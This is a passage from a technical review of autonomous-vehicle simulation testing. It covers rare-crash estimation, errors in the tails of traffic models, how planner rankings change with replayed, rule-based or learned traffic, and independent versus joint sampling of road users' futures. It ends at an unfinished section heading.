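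The team also drove a real car on two test tracks while a simulator surrounded it with virtual traffic. The estimates needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach a precision that would have taken plain sampling more than 20 million. However, testers calculate that precision from the crashes they have already seen, so it doesn't account for kinds of crash that have yet to appear. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*, note that importance sampling may not settle on an accurate value at all when assessors can run only five or ten tests. They instead choose a small set of representative scenes, and their limit on the error assumes that the planner resembles models they already have.

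Commercial planners are harder to test because they fail so rarely. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports far lower failure rates for them than for standard driver models. It leaves to future work how to prevent mode collapse, in which a search keeps finding the same kind of failure.

Subset simulation avoids weights. The tester splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, such as coming within two metres, then within one metre, and finally colliding. At each stage, new rollouts start from variations on those that came closest to a collision. A probability of one in a million might be split into six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. If all the rollouts were independent, a 10% error would take about 5,400 per stage, or 32,400 in total. They are not, so the real number is higher. Practitioners interviewed for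 *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use such techniques, but said that scenes with many dimensions remain a key difficulty.

### Errors in the traffic model's rare events

All these methods estimate how often the planner would crash in the base model's traffic. Feng and colleagues state that "unbiased" in their paper means agreement with their simulated natural traffic. If that traffic contains too few dangerous drivers, the estimated crash rate will be wrong, and importance sampling will produce it faster without correcting it.

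Suppose real drivers run a certain red light once in 10,000 approaches, and in one of every 100 such cases the tested vehicle is in the way and its planner fails to avoid a crash. The true crash probability is then one in a million per approach. The traffic model matches real driving in every other respect, but its drivers run the light only once in 100,000 approaches. The tester makes them run it in half of all rollouts. Each rollout in which they do should have a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, but the model's rate gives a weight of 0.00002. With enough rollouts, the tester gets an estimate of 0.1 crashes per million approaches, give or take 10%, which is a tenth of the true rate. More rollouts narrow the interval but don't correct this error. If a crash requires two rare mistakes and the model understates the probability of each tenfold, the estimate is 100 times too low.

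Errors of this size are quite likely, because driving data contains so few crashes. The recording cars in WOMD recorded about 570 hours of driving, while Zhao and colleagues calculate that an average American driver goes 38 years between police-reported crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash between one in a billion and one in a million per time step, so even very large datasets give noisy estimates.

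Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, measured how the assumed distribution of random deviations in driving affects simulated crash rates. Their model predicts a vehicle's acceleration and adds a random deviation. Many driver models draw this deviation from a normal distribution, which makes values beyond five standard deviations extremely rare. In recorded driving, such values were on average about 70,000 times more common than a normal distribution predicts. Simulated drivers with normally distributed deviations had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, whereas the real rate of roughly two per million miles would have produced about 70.

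The team instead proposes a distribution in which the chance of a deviation larger than *x* is

$$P(|\sigma| > x) = \left(1 + \frac{x}{a}\right)^{1/k}, \qquad a > 0,\; k < 0$$

This falls much more slowly for large *x*. With it, simulated human drivers crashed 3.1 times per million miles, close to the real rate, although the reported test statistic implies that this figure is based on only a handful of crashes. Two better-known heavy-tailed distributions, the Laplace and Student's *t*, fitted far better than the normal one but were still off by a factor of about ten for extreme deviations, so the tenfold error in the red-light example is plausible.

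### Calibrating the traffic to real crashes

Another solution is to adjust the traffic model until it crashes as often as people do. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Its model, NeuralNDE, uses a transformer trained on recorded traffic. The transformer by itself crashes far too often, so when two vehicles are about to collide, the simulator usually passes their movements to another network that steers them clear. It lets the conflict go ahead with a small probability, which the team set to match real crash data. Over about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, against 1.21 in reality.

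Chen and colleagues object that the model matches this rate only after a correction of several orders of magnitude. The team tuned NeuralNDE to that rate, so the close match is weak evidence that it captures why people crash. Its realistic distributions of impact severity and near misses are stronger evidence. The method also needs good crash records, which this roundabout had because it is among the most crash-prone in Michigan.

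Liu and colleagues build the causes of crashes into the traffic. At any step, a simulated driver may fail to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The team adjusts the probabilities of human errors and reruns the simulation until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. This should work better on roads with few recorded crashes, if people make the same mistakes there.

Even perfect calibration would show only that simulated drivers crash into one another as often as real ones do. A new planner may brake where no human would, and crash records don't show how often the driver behind would fail to react. Yan and colleagues themselves warn that people may drive differently around a self-driving car.

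Such errors matter less when comparing two planners in the same traffic only if both planners crash for the same reasons. The planner in the red-light example has a true crash probability of one in a million, but simulation estimates it at 0.1 per million. Suppose a second planner handles red-light runners well but crashes into cars that cut in, with a probability of 0.5 per million. If the traffic model simulates cut-ins accurately, its estimate for the second planner is also 0.5 per million. The first planner then looks five times safer than the second in simulation, although it crashes twice as often on the road.

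## Does reacting traffic give a truer verdict on a driving system?

Developers often use simulation to compare planners, for example to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. The winner sometimes depends on whether the simulated traffic is replayed, rule-based or learned, so developers can't simply use whichever is easiest to run. They need to know which result is closer to what would happen on the road. There is a fair amount of evidence on how rankings change with the type of traffic, but very little on which ranking is right.

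### A change of winner on nuPlan

In November 2025, the team behind *nuPlan-R* replaced the IDM cars in the nuPlan simulator with a learned diffusion model. The model moves only the *k* vehicles that interact most with the tested vehicle, and all the others repeat their recorded motion. To choose the *k* vehicles, the simulator gives each vehicle *i* a score:

$$I_i = w_d\, e^{-d_i/d_0} + w_v\, \frac{|v_i|}{\max |v|} + w_h\left(1 - |\cos \Delta\theta_i|\right)$$

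Here *d*ᵢ is the distance to the tested vehicle, *v*ᵢ the relative speed and Δθᵢ the difference in heading. The constant *d*₀ sets how quickly the score falls with distance, and the *w*'s are weights.

The team ran the same planners in both kinds of traffic, on a random set of scenes and a set of hard ones. Scores range from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress and comfort.

| What drives the tested vehicle | Random set, IDM traffic | Random set, learned traffic | Hard set, IDM traffic | Hard set, learned traffic |
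|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| IDM (rules) | 72.42 | 70.75 | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.64 | 66.28 | 52.44 | 51.12 |
| The recorded human drive | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |

PDM-Closed generates several candidate trajectories with IDM, briefly simulates each and follows the best one. On the hard set with IDM traffic, it and a close variant beat every other planner. With learned traffic, both fell behind PlanTF and Diffusion-Planner, which learned by imitating human drivers. On the random set, PDM-Closed still led with learned traffic. The team concludes that learned planners do better with learned traffic than with IDM traffic, which is true of four of the five they tested. The scores of the fifth, RasterModel,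 fell slightly on both sets.

PlanTF outscored PDM-Closed in the learned traffic even though it failed slightly more often. In nuPlan, a planner scores zero for a scene if it has a serious failure, such as a bad collision or leaving the road. PDM-Closed avoided a zero in 80.88% of the hard scenes and PlanTF in 79.41%. Dividing each planner's score by its share of non-zero scenes gives an average of 83 for PDM-Closed and 92 for PlanTF in the scenes they got through. PlanTF's lead therefore came from things like comfort and safety margins. A developer who cares mainly about serious failures would consider the two about equal.

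### Replayed cars in the reacting traffic

The new traffic is partly log replay, which favours any planner that stays close to the recorded human drive. Results from ordinary nuPlan scenes suggest that this could account for much of the change. On Val14, a widely used set of these scenes, Huang and colleagues list Diffusion-Planner, an imitator, at 82.80 among IDM cars and 89.87 among replayed ones, while the rule-based PDM-Closed hardly changes, from 92.12 to 92.84. On the random set of *nuPlan-R*, switching from IDM to the learned traffic raised Diffusion-Planner's score by five points and lowered PDM-Closed's by one. The two patterns are similar, even though replayed cars don't react to anything. To measure how much the reactions themselves contribute, the team would have to run the same scenes, especially the hard ones, with fully replayed traffic.

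*CaRL* offers another explanation for why the imitators struggle with IDM, which is that they trained on recorded traffic and adapt poorly to cars that behave differently. CaRL's own planner, trained by reinforcement learning, scores 91.3 among replayed cars and 90.6 among IDM cars. If this explanation is right, imitators may do better in the learned traffic because it resembles what they trained on. That advantage would be fair if real traffic also resembles the learned traffic.

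In the late merge, the selection rule might also leave B out of the reacting group. B is travelling in the same direction as the tested vehicle and at nearly the same speed, so the second and third terms of its score are close to zero and only its distance can get it selected. A car on the opposite carriageway has a high relative speed and might take B's place, although it has nothing to do with the merge. B would then repeat its recorded motion and drive through the tested vehicle, as in ordinary replay.

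### Traffic that resembles the planner

The old benchmark, nuPlan, had its own bias. It uses IDM both to move the traffic and as a baseline planner, as *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) explains, and PDM-Closed builds its candidates with the same formula. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) argues that such passive traffic can hide a planner's flaws and bias the rankings.

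*nuPlan-R* may have replaced this bias with the opposite one. Its traffic model and the new winner, Diffusion-Planner, are both diffusion models built on the same type of transformer. *nuPlan-R* also measured the realism of its traffic with Diffusion-Planner driving the tested vehicle, so the results may not hold for traffic around other planners.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of bias more directly by running each planner against eight types of traffic. The planners included PDM-Closed and a network trained by self-play with the PPO method. Four of the traffic types came from a second self-play network, which takes its reward weights as an input. By changing the weights, the team could make this network drive aggressively, normally or cautiously, or mix the three styles in one scene.

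The table shows the scores on 1,000 scenes drawn at random from WOMD. A planner gets zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. The realism scores use the 2024 version of the WOSAC metrics.

| Traffic | Realism of the traffic | PDM-Closed | PPO planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.80 | 56.9 | 53.4 |
| SMART | 0.74 | 61.1 | 56.8 |
| IDM | 0.67 | 63.9 | 58.1 |
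| Copies of the PPO planner | 0.64 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| Self-play, normal | 0.70 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| Self-play, aggressive | 0.69 | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| Self-play, mixed | 0.69 | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| Self-play, cautious | 0.68 | 47.7 | 52.3 |

PDM-Closed wins in the first four types of traffic and loses in the last four. The same planner wins in traffic simulated by SMART, the most realistic of the reacting models, as in IDM traffic, so a more realistic traffic model does not necessarily change the result. Distelzweig and colleagues note that PDM-Closed cannot change lanes and that cautious cars block it. The PPO planner is more assertive, so slow traffic hurts it less.

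The choice of scenes mattered more than the choice of traffic. On another 1,000 scenes that the team selected for dense interaction, the PPO planner won in all eight types of traffic, by 45.1 to 24.1 among IDM cars and by 47.2 to 30.4 among SMART cars. *nuPlan-R* also found that the winner changed only in the hard scenes. A developer who tests on routine scenes and upgrades only the traffic could easily miss the difference between planners.

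The PPO planner caused the fewest collisions among copies of itself, the traffic it had trained with, and the most among replayed cars. In the interactive scenes, its collision rate among its own copies was close to zero throughout training. Among IDM cars, the rate was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve, even after 100 billion training steps. A developer who tests a planner in the traffic it trained with will therefore get a collision rate that is too low, whatever that traffic's realism score.

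### Fewer collisions, same ranking

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, found that four planners ranked the same with reacting traffic as with replayed traffic. The planners drive from sensor data, which the simulator provides by rendering camera images and laser returns. The team ran 656 pairs of episodes. In each pair, one episode used replayed traffic and the other used vehicles that follow their recorded path until something blocks them and then brake according to IDM.

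| | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision that was not the planner's fault | 195 | 9 |
| Episodes with a collision that was the planner's fault | 113 | 139 |

Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions of the kind that replay typically causes, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested vehicle.

The paper's abstract also states that replay under-counts the collisions that planners cause. The rise from 113 to 139 fits this claim, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to +10 percentage points, so the rise could be due to chance. It could also arise because the planner has less opportunity to cause a crash if a replayed car hits the tested vehicle early in an episode.

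The planners ranked in the same order in both kinds of traffic, although planners with adjacent ranks scored too closely to separate. Some of the collisions blamed on the planners may have come from poor images, since only 64% of the at-fault collisions in reacting traffic happened when the rendered images met the team's standard for reliability.

These results suggest a simpler remedy than reacting traffic: keep the replay and ignore collisions that were not the planner's fault. That works in the common case where the tested vehicle is a little slow and a replayed car runs into it, but not for the late merge. Li and colleagues excuse the planner whenever a faster vehicle hits it from behind, so B's collision would not count, even though the planner chose a ten-metre gap and then slowed down. The reacting test would also miss the fault, because an IDM car in B's place would brake hard enough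 to avoid the collision. To detect it, the developer needs to make B respond as a person would, or measure how hard the planner makes other drivers brake.

### The case for short tests without reactions

Some researchers think most comparisons don't need a full interactive simulation. Simulating camera images at ten steps a second takes a lot of computation, and a test that uses less is good enough if it ranks planners correctly.

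*NAVSIM* (2024) describes the best-known test of this kind. The planner receives real sensor data once and plans the next four seconds. The simulator then carries out the whole plan without consulting the planner again, while the other road users repeat their recorded motion. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, classes this as open-loop evaluation with metrics taken from simulation. The score is

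$$\text{score} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

NC is 0 if the planner causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the vehicle leaves the drivable area. The other three terms measure progress, time to collision and comfort. A plan that keeps a safe distance, drives smoothly and makes 80% of the possible progress gets (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92.

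The team removed easy scenes because, on unfiltered data, a vehicle that just kept its speed and heading scored 79%, while humans scored 91%. After filtering, the vehicle scored 22% and humans scored 95%.

They then compared these scores with full nuPlan simulations for 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners. The scores agreed with the closed-loop results much better than the distance from the human trajectory did. Across this wide range of planners, replacing the replayed cars with reacting IDM cars in the closed-loop runs had little effect on the correlation.

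A four-second test cannot show how a planner handles its own errors, because the planner acts only once. The test can also end too early. In the late merge, B takes almost four seconds to close the gap after the tested vehicle slows down, so a test that starts on the slip road ends before B arrives.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, addressed both problems by adding a second stage, which became NAVSIM v2:

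1. The planner plans four seconds from a real recording, and the simulator carries out the plan among IDM cars.
2. Before any planner takes the test, the team renders camera images for a range of positions around the place the human driver reached after four seconds. They are half a metre apart sideways and five metres apart along the road.
3. The planner makes a new four-second plan from each of these positions, and each plan gets a score.
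4. The positions closest to where the planner's first plan ended count most.

If the first plan ends at *x̂* and the second-stage positions are *x*ᵢ with scores *s*₂ᵢ, the final score is

$$s = s_1 \,\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_{2i}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - \hat{x}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *s*₁ is the first-stage score and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. A planner that tends to drift towards the kerb is thus tested mostly on whether it can recover from there.

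Across 83 planners, the method's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the two tests would rank about 85% of planner pairs in the same order at a correlation of 0.89, and 81% at 0.83. The method calls the planner 13 times per scene on average instead of 80, and the calls can run in parallel.

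However, the closed-loop scores in this comparison come from nuPlan with IDM traffic. A high correlation shows that pseudo-simulation can replace that test, along with any errors in it. Cao and colleagues say they do not claim a correlation with performance on real roads. The 83 planners also range from ones that hold a constant speed to the best entries on nuPlan. Almost any sensible test can separate planners that different, but developers usually compare planners that are much closer in performance.

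Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, looked at more advanced planners and a different simulator. They collected published results for eight systems on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with synthetic images. The rank correlation was 0.90, but with only eight systems, the 95% interval is roughly 0.55 to 0.98. NAVSIM was least informative about collisions, which matter most for safety. Its collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for its progress score. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

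SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight and came third on NAVSIM, but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the scoring protocol they used reports slow driving separately from the main score, so the reason is unclear.

### Is the new ranking closer to the road?

The recorded human drive can be used to check whether simulated traffic is realistic. The drive happened and nearly always ended safely, so it should score well in realistic traffic. On the hard set of *nuPlan-R*, it scored 68.80 among IDM cars, below PDM-Closed at 75.19. In the learned traffic, it scored 85.85 and beat every planner. This is good evidence that IDM traffic is wrong in some way that affects scores.

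Good traffic has to pass this test, but passing is weaker evidence that the learned traffic is right. Plain log replay also passes almost perfectly, and it is still a bad way to test a new planner.

*nuPlan-R* also compared its traffic with recordings. The learned model's distribution of times to collision was much closer to the recorded one than IDM's was, with a divergence of 0.015 compared with 0.062. With the learned model, 4.8% of vehicles left the drivable area, compared with 4.4% in the recordings and none with IDM. Some of the cars were replayed from the recordings, so part of this match is automatic.

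A more basic problem is that matching recordings does not show whether a traffic model correctly predicts how people would react to a new planner. Rahmani and colleagues call this ability counterfactual validity under intervention, and list it among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation had not fully addressed. A model can match every recorded statistic and still get B's response to a late merge wrong if late merges were rare in the data.

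The pedestrians in *AETHER* show how such a gap gets filled. While a simulated pedestrian waits near the kerb, the probability of stepping out within a short time Δ*t* is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t}$$

The rate λ depends on the gap in traffic, the waiting time, whether there is a marked crossing, the distance to the kerb, the walking speed and whether the approaching vehicle is giving way. Li and colleagues fitted most of these effects to recorded pedestrians, but the recordings contained few cases of a vehicle giving way, so they assumed the strength of that effect. In simulation, the pedestrians stepped out earlier in 92% of the cases in which the tested vehicle gave way. This behaviour is plausible, but it mostly reflects the assumption, which would also affect the score of any planner that gives way more or less often than human drivers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have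 not tested whether their reacting traffic matches real driving.

The companies that operate driverless cars are in a better position to check simulated results against real ones. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes replay as insufficient and calls closed-loop simulation the most realistic assessment. Waymo says its automated critic examines tens of billions of simulated miles, along with the millions its cars drive each week. Because Waymo has seen both simulated and real results, its preference for reacting traffic is some evidence in favor of it. But it gives no figures on how well the simulated results predicted the real ones, so outsiders can't check its judgment.

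### The comparison that would settle it

An operator could answer the question by running two versions of its software on the road at the same time, assigned at random to cars on the same routes. Before the road results came in, it would simulate both versions in replayed, IDM and learned traffic and record the predicted difference between them for each kind of traffic. The best traffic model is the one whose prediction is closest to the difference measured on the road.

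Crashes are too rare for this. Suppose one version crashes 20% more often than the other. Over the same distance, the expected counts are *n* and 1.2*n*, and their difference, 0.2*n*, has a standard deviation of √(2.2*n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the operator needs it to be about 2.8 standard deviations:

$$0.2\,n = 2.8\sqrt{2.2\,n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 430$$

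At the American average of 1.9 crashes per million miles, each version would have to drive about 230 million miles to have 430 crashes. Together, the two versions would need about 460 million miles, more than twice Waymo's 200 million. New software would replace both versions long before then.

Milder events are much more practical. If the driver behind has to brake sharply once in every 1,000 miles, each version needs only about 430,000 miles. These events also show how people react to the planner, which is the point in dispute. The operator could collect every merge into a gap of about ten metres, keep these merges out of the traffic model's training data, and compare how hard the real and simulated drivers behind braked. The comparison should give most weight to situations where the planner did something human drivers seldom do, because even a model that has only memorised ordinary traffic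 will look accurate in the others.

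## Independent or joint sampling of road users' futures

A traffic model can predict each driver correctly and still get their collisions wrong. Take again the merge at which exactly one of two cars yields in the recordings, each of them half the time. A perfect marginal model gives the cars, A and B, a 50% chance each of going. If the simulator draws the two cars' whole futures independently, it multiplies these probabilities:

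| | Recordings | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B waits | 50% | 25% |
| A waits, B goes | 50% | 25% |
| Both go | 0% | 25% |
| Both wait | 0% | 25% |

Half of the rollouts now contain an outcome that never happened in the recordings. More data or a larger network would not help, because both marginal predictions are already exactly right. The problem is worse in busy scenes, since with five such meetings, 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of rollouts include at least one where both cars go.

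If A is the tested vehicle, a developer may blame its planner for a crash that the sampling caused. The developer more easily overlooks a rollout in which both cars wait, because nothing crashes, but learns little from it about how the planner merges.

### Failures with a shared cause

Independent sampling can also make crashes seem too rare. Suppose A and B are both approaching a stationary lorry, and each fails to brake only when thick fog blinds them both, which happens in 1% of cases. They then fail together in 1% of cases, but sampling them independently gives a joint failure rate of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If a planner avoids a crash when one driver fails to brake but not when both do, its estimated crash rate will be a hundred times too low.

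This is the extreme case, because two drivers can't fail together more often than either of them fails. But a weaker shared cause can also make joint failures much more common. If fog occurs in 2% of cases and each driver fails only in fog, independently in half of those cases, each still fails 1% of the time overall. Both fail in 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of cases, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were fully independent.

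The same formula covers the merge and the fog. If two events each have probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between them, the probability that both happen is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

At the merge, *p* is 0.5 and the correlation ρ is −1, because one car goes exactly when the other does not, so the joint probability is 0. In the fog that blinds everyone, *p* is 0.01 and ρ is 1, so the joint probability is 0.01. Marginal predictions give *p* but not ρ, and independent sampling sets ρ to 0 in both cases.

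### Independence within a short step

Token models such as SMART also draw road users' moves independently, but only within a step. This is a much weaker assumption than independence over the whole future. Let *τ*ⁱ be the whole trajectory of road user *i* and *u*ₜⁱ its move at step *t*. The two kinds of sampling are

$$\text{whole futures: } \prod_i p(\tau^i \mid \text{recorded past}) \qquad\quad \text{step by step: } \prod_t \prod_i p(u_t^i \mid \text{everything before } t)$$

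In step-by-step sampling, road user B's tenth move can depend on road user A's first nine. Recent models, including the one in *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026), still sample this way.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this helps. A and B are both standing at a junction. In each tenth of a second, each car starts with probability *h* = 0.05, as long as it has not seen the other move. Once it has, it stays where it is. In any one step, both cars start with probability *h*², and exactly one starts with probability 2*h*(1 − *h*). If neither starts, they are back where they were, so we can ignore those steps. The share of meetings in which both start is therefore

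$$\frac{h^2}{h^2 + 2h(1-h)} = \frac{h}{2-h} = \frac{0.05}{1.95} \approx 2.6\%$$

Suppose the cars observe each other only once every *k* steps and carry out their plans in between. Each car starts during an interval with probability *H* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵏ, and by the same argument both cars start in a fraction *H*/(2 − *H*) of meetings. If the cars re-plan once a second, *k* is 10, *H* is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, and both start in about 25% of meetings.

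| Re-planning interval | One car starts within it | Both start in the same interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 5% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 s | 23% | 13% |
| 1 s | 40% | 25% |
| 2 s | 64% | 47% |

SMART re-plans every half-second, while MTR+++, from the 2023 challenge, re-planned every two seconds. The percentages show how quickly the problem returns as the interval grows, although they were not measured on these two models.

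Two cars that both pull away from a standstill usually have room to stop before they crash, because a car accelerating at 1.4 m/s² covers only 0.7 metres in the first second. Cars travelling at motorway speed may not have enough room.

Some of these conflicts happen in real traffic. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) defends a half-second step on the grounds that an unimpaired driver needs at least that long to come off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes. Because of this delay, real drivers sometimes start moving at the same time. A simulator should match how often this happens, and a model with short steps can learn the delay from recordings.

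Diffusion models draw all simulated agents' next few seconds together, so they can re-plan less often without making those agents conflict with one another. But the tested vehicle's planner is a separate program and isn't included in that draw. In the example, suppose B re-plans once a second and the planner observes the scene at every step. The planner can give way if B starts first, but B can't give way if the planner starts first, and both still start in about 14% of meetings. To reduce this, B must either re-plan more often or receive the planner's intended moves in advance. However, models trained in open loop lose realism when they re-plan often from their own output.

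### Cues that the recording leaves out

Independent sampling loses some coordination even when the steps are very short. *Trajeglish* (Philion, Peng and Fidler, 2023) lists several reasons why road users' moves may be linked within a single step. Drivers make eye contact and use turn signals, which the recordings generally leave out. They may have settled who goes first before the recording began. They also react to each other between the moments when their positions are recorded.

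Suppose A's driver waves B through. On a real road, B then goes and A waits, without hesitation. The model's input represents the cars as two stationary boxes and doesn't record the wave, so the model may start both cars or leave both waiting. The input also omits fog. The model can infer fog only from how people drive, for example by making B more likely to brake late after A has done so. That inference comes too late if both drivers brake late at the same moment.

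Philion and colleagues' solution is to draw road users one after another within each step. The second road user's move depends on the first's, the third's on both, and so on:

$$p(u_t^1, \dots, u_t^N \mid \text{past}) = p(u_t^1 \mid \text{past})\; p(u_t^2 \mid u_t^1, \text{past}) \cdots p(u_t^N \mid u_t^1, \dots, u_t^{N-1}, \text{past})$$

Any joint distribution can be factored this way, so sampling road users one after another loses nothing in principle. Rahmani and colleagues object that the order is arbitrary and that whoever comes first moves without information about the others. Every order would give the same distribution if the probabilities were exact, but a trained model only approximates them, so the order can affect the result. Sequential sampling also takes longer, because a full WOSAC scene with 128 road users and 80 time steps needs up to 10,240 draws in sequence instead of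 80 rounds of simultaneous draws.

The team measured how much a road user's next move depends on the moves others have already made in the same step. Including those moves always improved the prediction, but it helped much less once the model had more than four steps of history. The team also trained an otherwise identical model without them. When each model controlled every road user, the one that included those moves produced significantly fewer vehicle collisions, and the difference was clearest when the simulation started from a single moment.

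WOSAC gives models one second of history, so independence within a step should usually do little harm there. But the measured dependence is averaged over all moves, and most moves involve no negotiation. Philion and colleagues expect coordination within a step to matter in rare cases, which may be the ones a tester is looking for.

### How joint models keep futures consistent

*JFP*, from Waymo, starts with marginal predictions and corrects them. A network proposes six trajectories for each road user, and another part of the model scores how well each pair of trajectories fits together. The probability of a whole scene *s* is then

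$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i E_i(s_i) - \sum_{(i,j)} E_{ij}(s_i, s_j)\Big)$$

*E*ᵢ is the negative logarithm of a trajectory's marginal probability, and *E*ᵢⱼ is a penalty for incompatible pairs of trajectories. At the merge, a penalty of 5 for "both go" and "both wait" would reduce the probability of each from 25% to about 0.3%. Checking every combination is impractical in traffic, since ten cars with six possible trajectories each have about 60 million combinations. JFP therefore links only cars whose most likely trajectories come close together, and passes probabilities along the links.

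The penalties have to be learned. When the team instead banned pairs of overlapping trajectories, overlaps fell slightly further than with JFP's learned penalties, but the average error for pairs of nearby road users rose from 0.36 to 0.45 metres. A ban rules out the collision but doesn't help predict which driver would have yielded.

Ngiam, Caine and colleagues (2021), in *Scene Transformer*, train a network to output six futures, each with a trajectory for every road user. One change in the training objective makes the model marginal or joint. If *d*ᵢᵏ is the distance between road user *i*'s trajectory in future *k* and its recorded one, the two objectives are

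$$\text{marginal: } \sum_i \min_k d_i^k \qquad\qquad \text{joint: } \min_k \sum_i d_i^k$$

Suppose car A went and car B waited in the recording, and the model predicts two futures. A car that does the opposite of what it did in the recording is eight metres from its recorded position on average.

| Predicted future | A's error | B's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | 0 m | 8 m | 8 m |
| Both wait | 8 m | 0 m | 8 m |

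The marginal objective takes A's error from the top row and B's from the bottom row. The result is 0, a perfect score, even though neither predicted future ever happens. The joint objective must take both errors from the same row, which gives 8, so training pushes the model towards a future in which A goes and B waits.

MotionLM keeps road users' futures consistent by sampling them step by step. Every half-second, it picks one of 169 motion tokens for each road user, based on what the others have done so far. Another approach draws random numbers to represent drivers' goals and styles, then passes them all through one network that produces a single scene. If all road users shared some of those numbers, the network could represent conditions that affect everyone, such as fog. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* draws separate numbers for each road user and relies on the network to reconcile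 them, but suggests a shared variable as future work.

### Errors for one person and for the whole scene

The usual accuracy metrics have the same weakness as the marginal objective because they use the best of several predictions for each road user separately, even if those predictions come from different futures. A joint metric uses one future for all road users and averages their errors in it.

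Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, compared marginal and joint errors on recordings of pedestrians, with 20 predicted futures per scene. Joint errors were often about twice as large as marginal ones, and the methods ranked differently on the two measures. MemoNet had the lowest marginal error, at 0.22 metres against 0.23 for AgentFormer, but AgentFormer had the lower joint error, at 0.38 metres against 0.43.

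The gap is much larger in crowded scenes. AgentFormer's error rose from 0.45 to 0.48 metres in a scene with 1.4 pedestrians on average, and from 0.25 to 0.62 metres in one with 25.7. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because even if 25 people ignored each other, 20 futures would rarely include one that was right about all of them. A large gap therefore does not prove that a model handles interaction badly.

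Collision rates are more direct evidence. When Weng and colleagues added a joint term to AgentFormer's training objective, the average share of pedestrians who collided in its predictions fell from 6.3% to 5.4%. The share in the recordings was 0.5%, so most of the false collisions remained.

### Overlaps between predicted vehicles

Two older comparisons on WOMD used marginal and joint models that were otherwise similar. The models predict a trajectory for each of two interacting road users in a scene, and the overlap rate is the share of scenes in which those trajectories collide. *JFP* gives the figures for Scene Transformer.

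| | Marginal version | Joint version |
|---|---|---|
| Scene Transformer (2021) | 9.1% | 4.6% |
| MotionLM (2023) | 4.0% | 2.9% |

Joint prediction helped in both cases, and Seff and colleagues' examples look much like the merge. In one, the marginal model predicts that a car will change lanes and the car behind will drive into it, while the joint model predicts that the car behind will slow down. JFP gets a similar result without step-by-step sampling. Its overlap rate on the test scenes was 2.7%, compared with 2.6% for MotionLM.

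These rates probably understate the problem for simulation, because they use only the most likely prediction. Suppose car A goes first in 60% of meetings with car B, and B goes first in the other 40%. A marginal model's most likely prediction is that A goes and B waits. Those futures are consistent, so the pair adds nothing to the model's overlap rate. But if a simulator samples the two futures independently, both cars go in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of rollouts.

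The overlap rate also needs to be paired with a second metric because, as *JFP* points out, a model that predicts that nobody will move gets a perfect score. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* defines overlap to include collisions between jointly predicted trajectories, but according to *JFP*, Waymo's official tool compares predictions only with recorded road users. A predicted car could therefore drive through another predicted car without affecting the official overlap rate.

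Seff and colleagues also varied how often the two road users observed each other. Observing twice a second instead of only once at the start reduced a single model's average joint error from 1.07 to 1.03 metres. Observing once a second achieved most of that gain, and the remaining difference was within the variation between training runs. These results don't establish that a one-second interval is short enough for simulation, because the error is calculated from the best of six predictions and conflicts in the other five don't affect it.

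### The 2025 comparison

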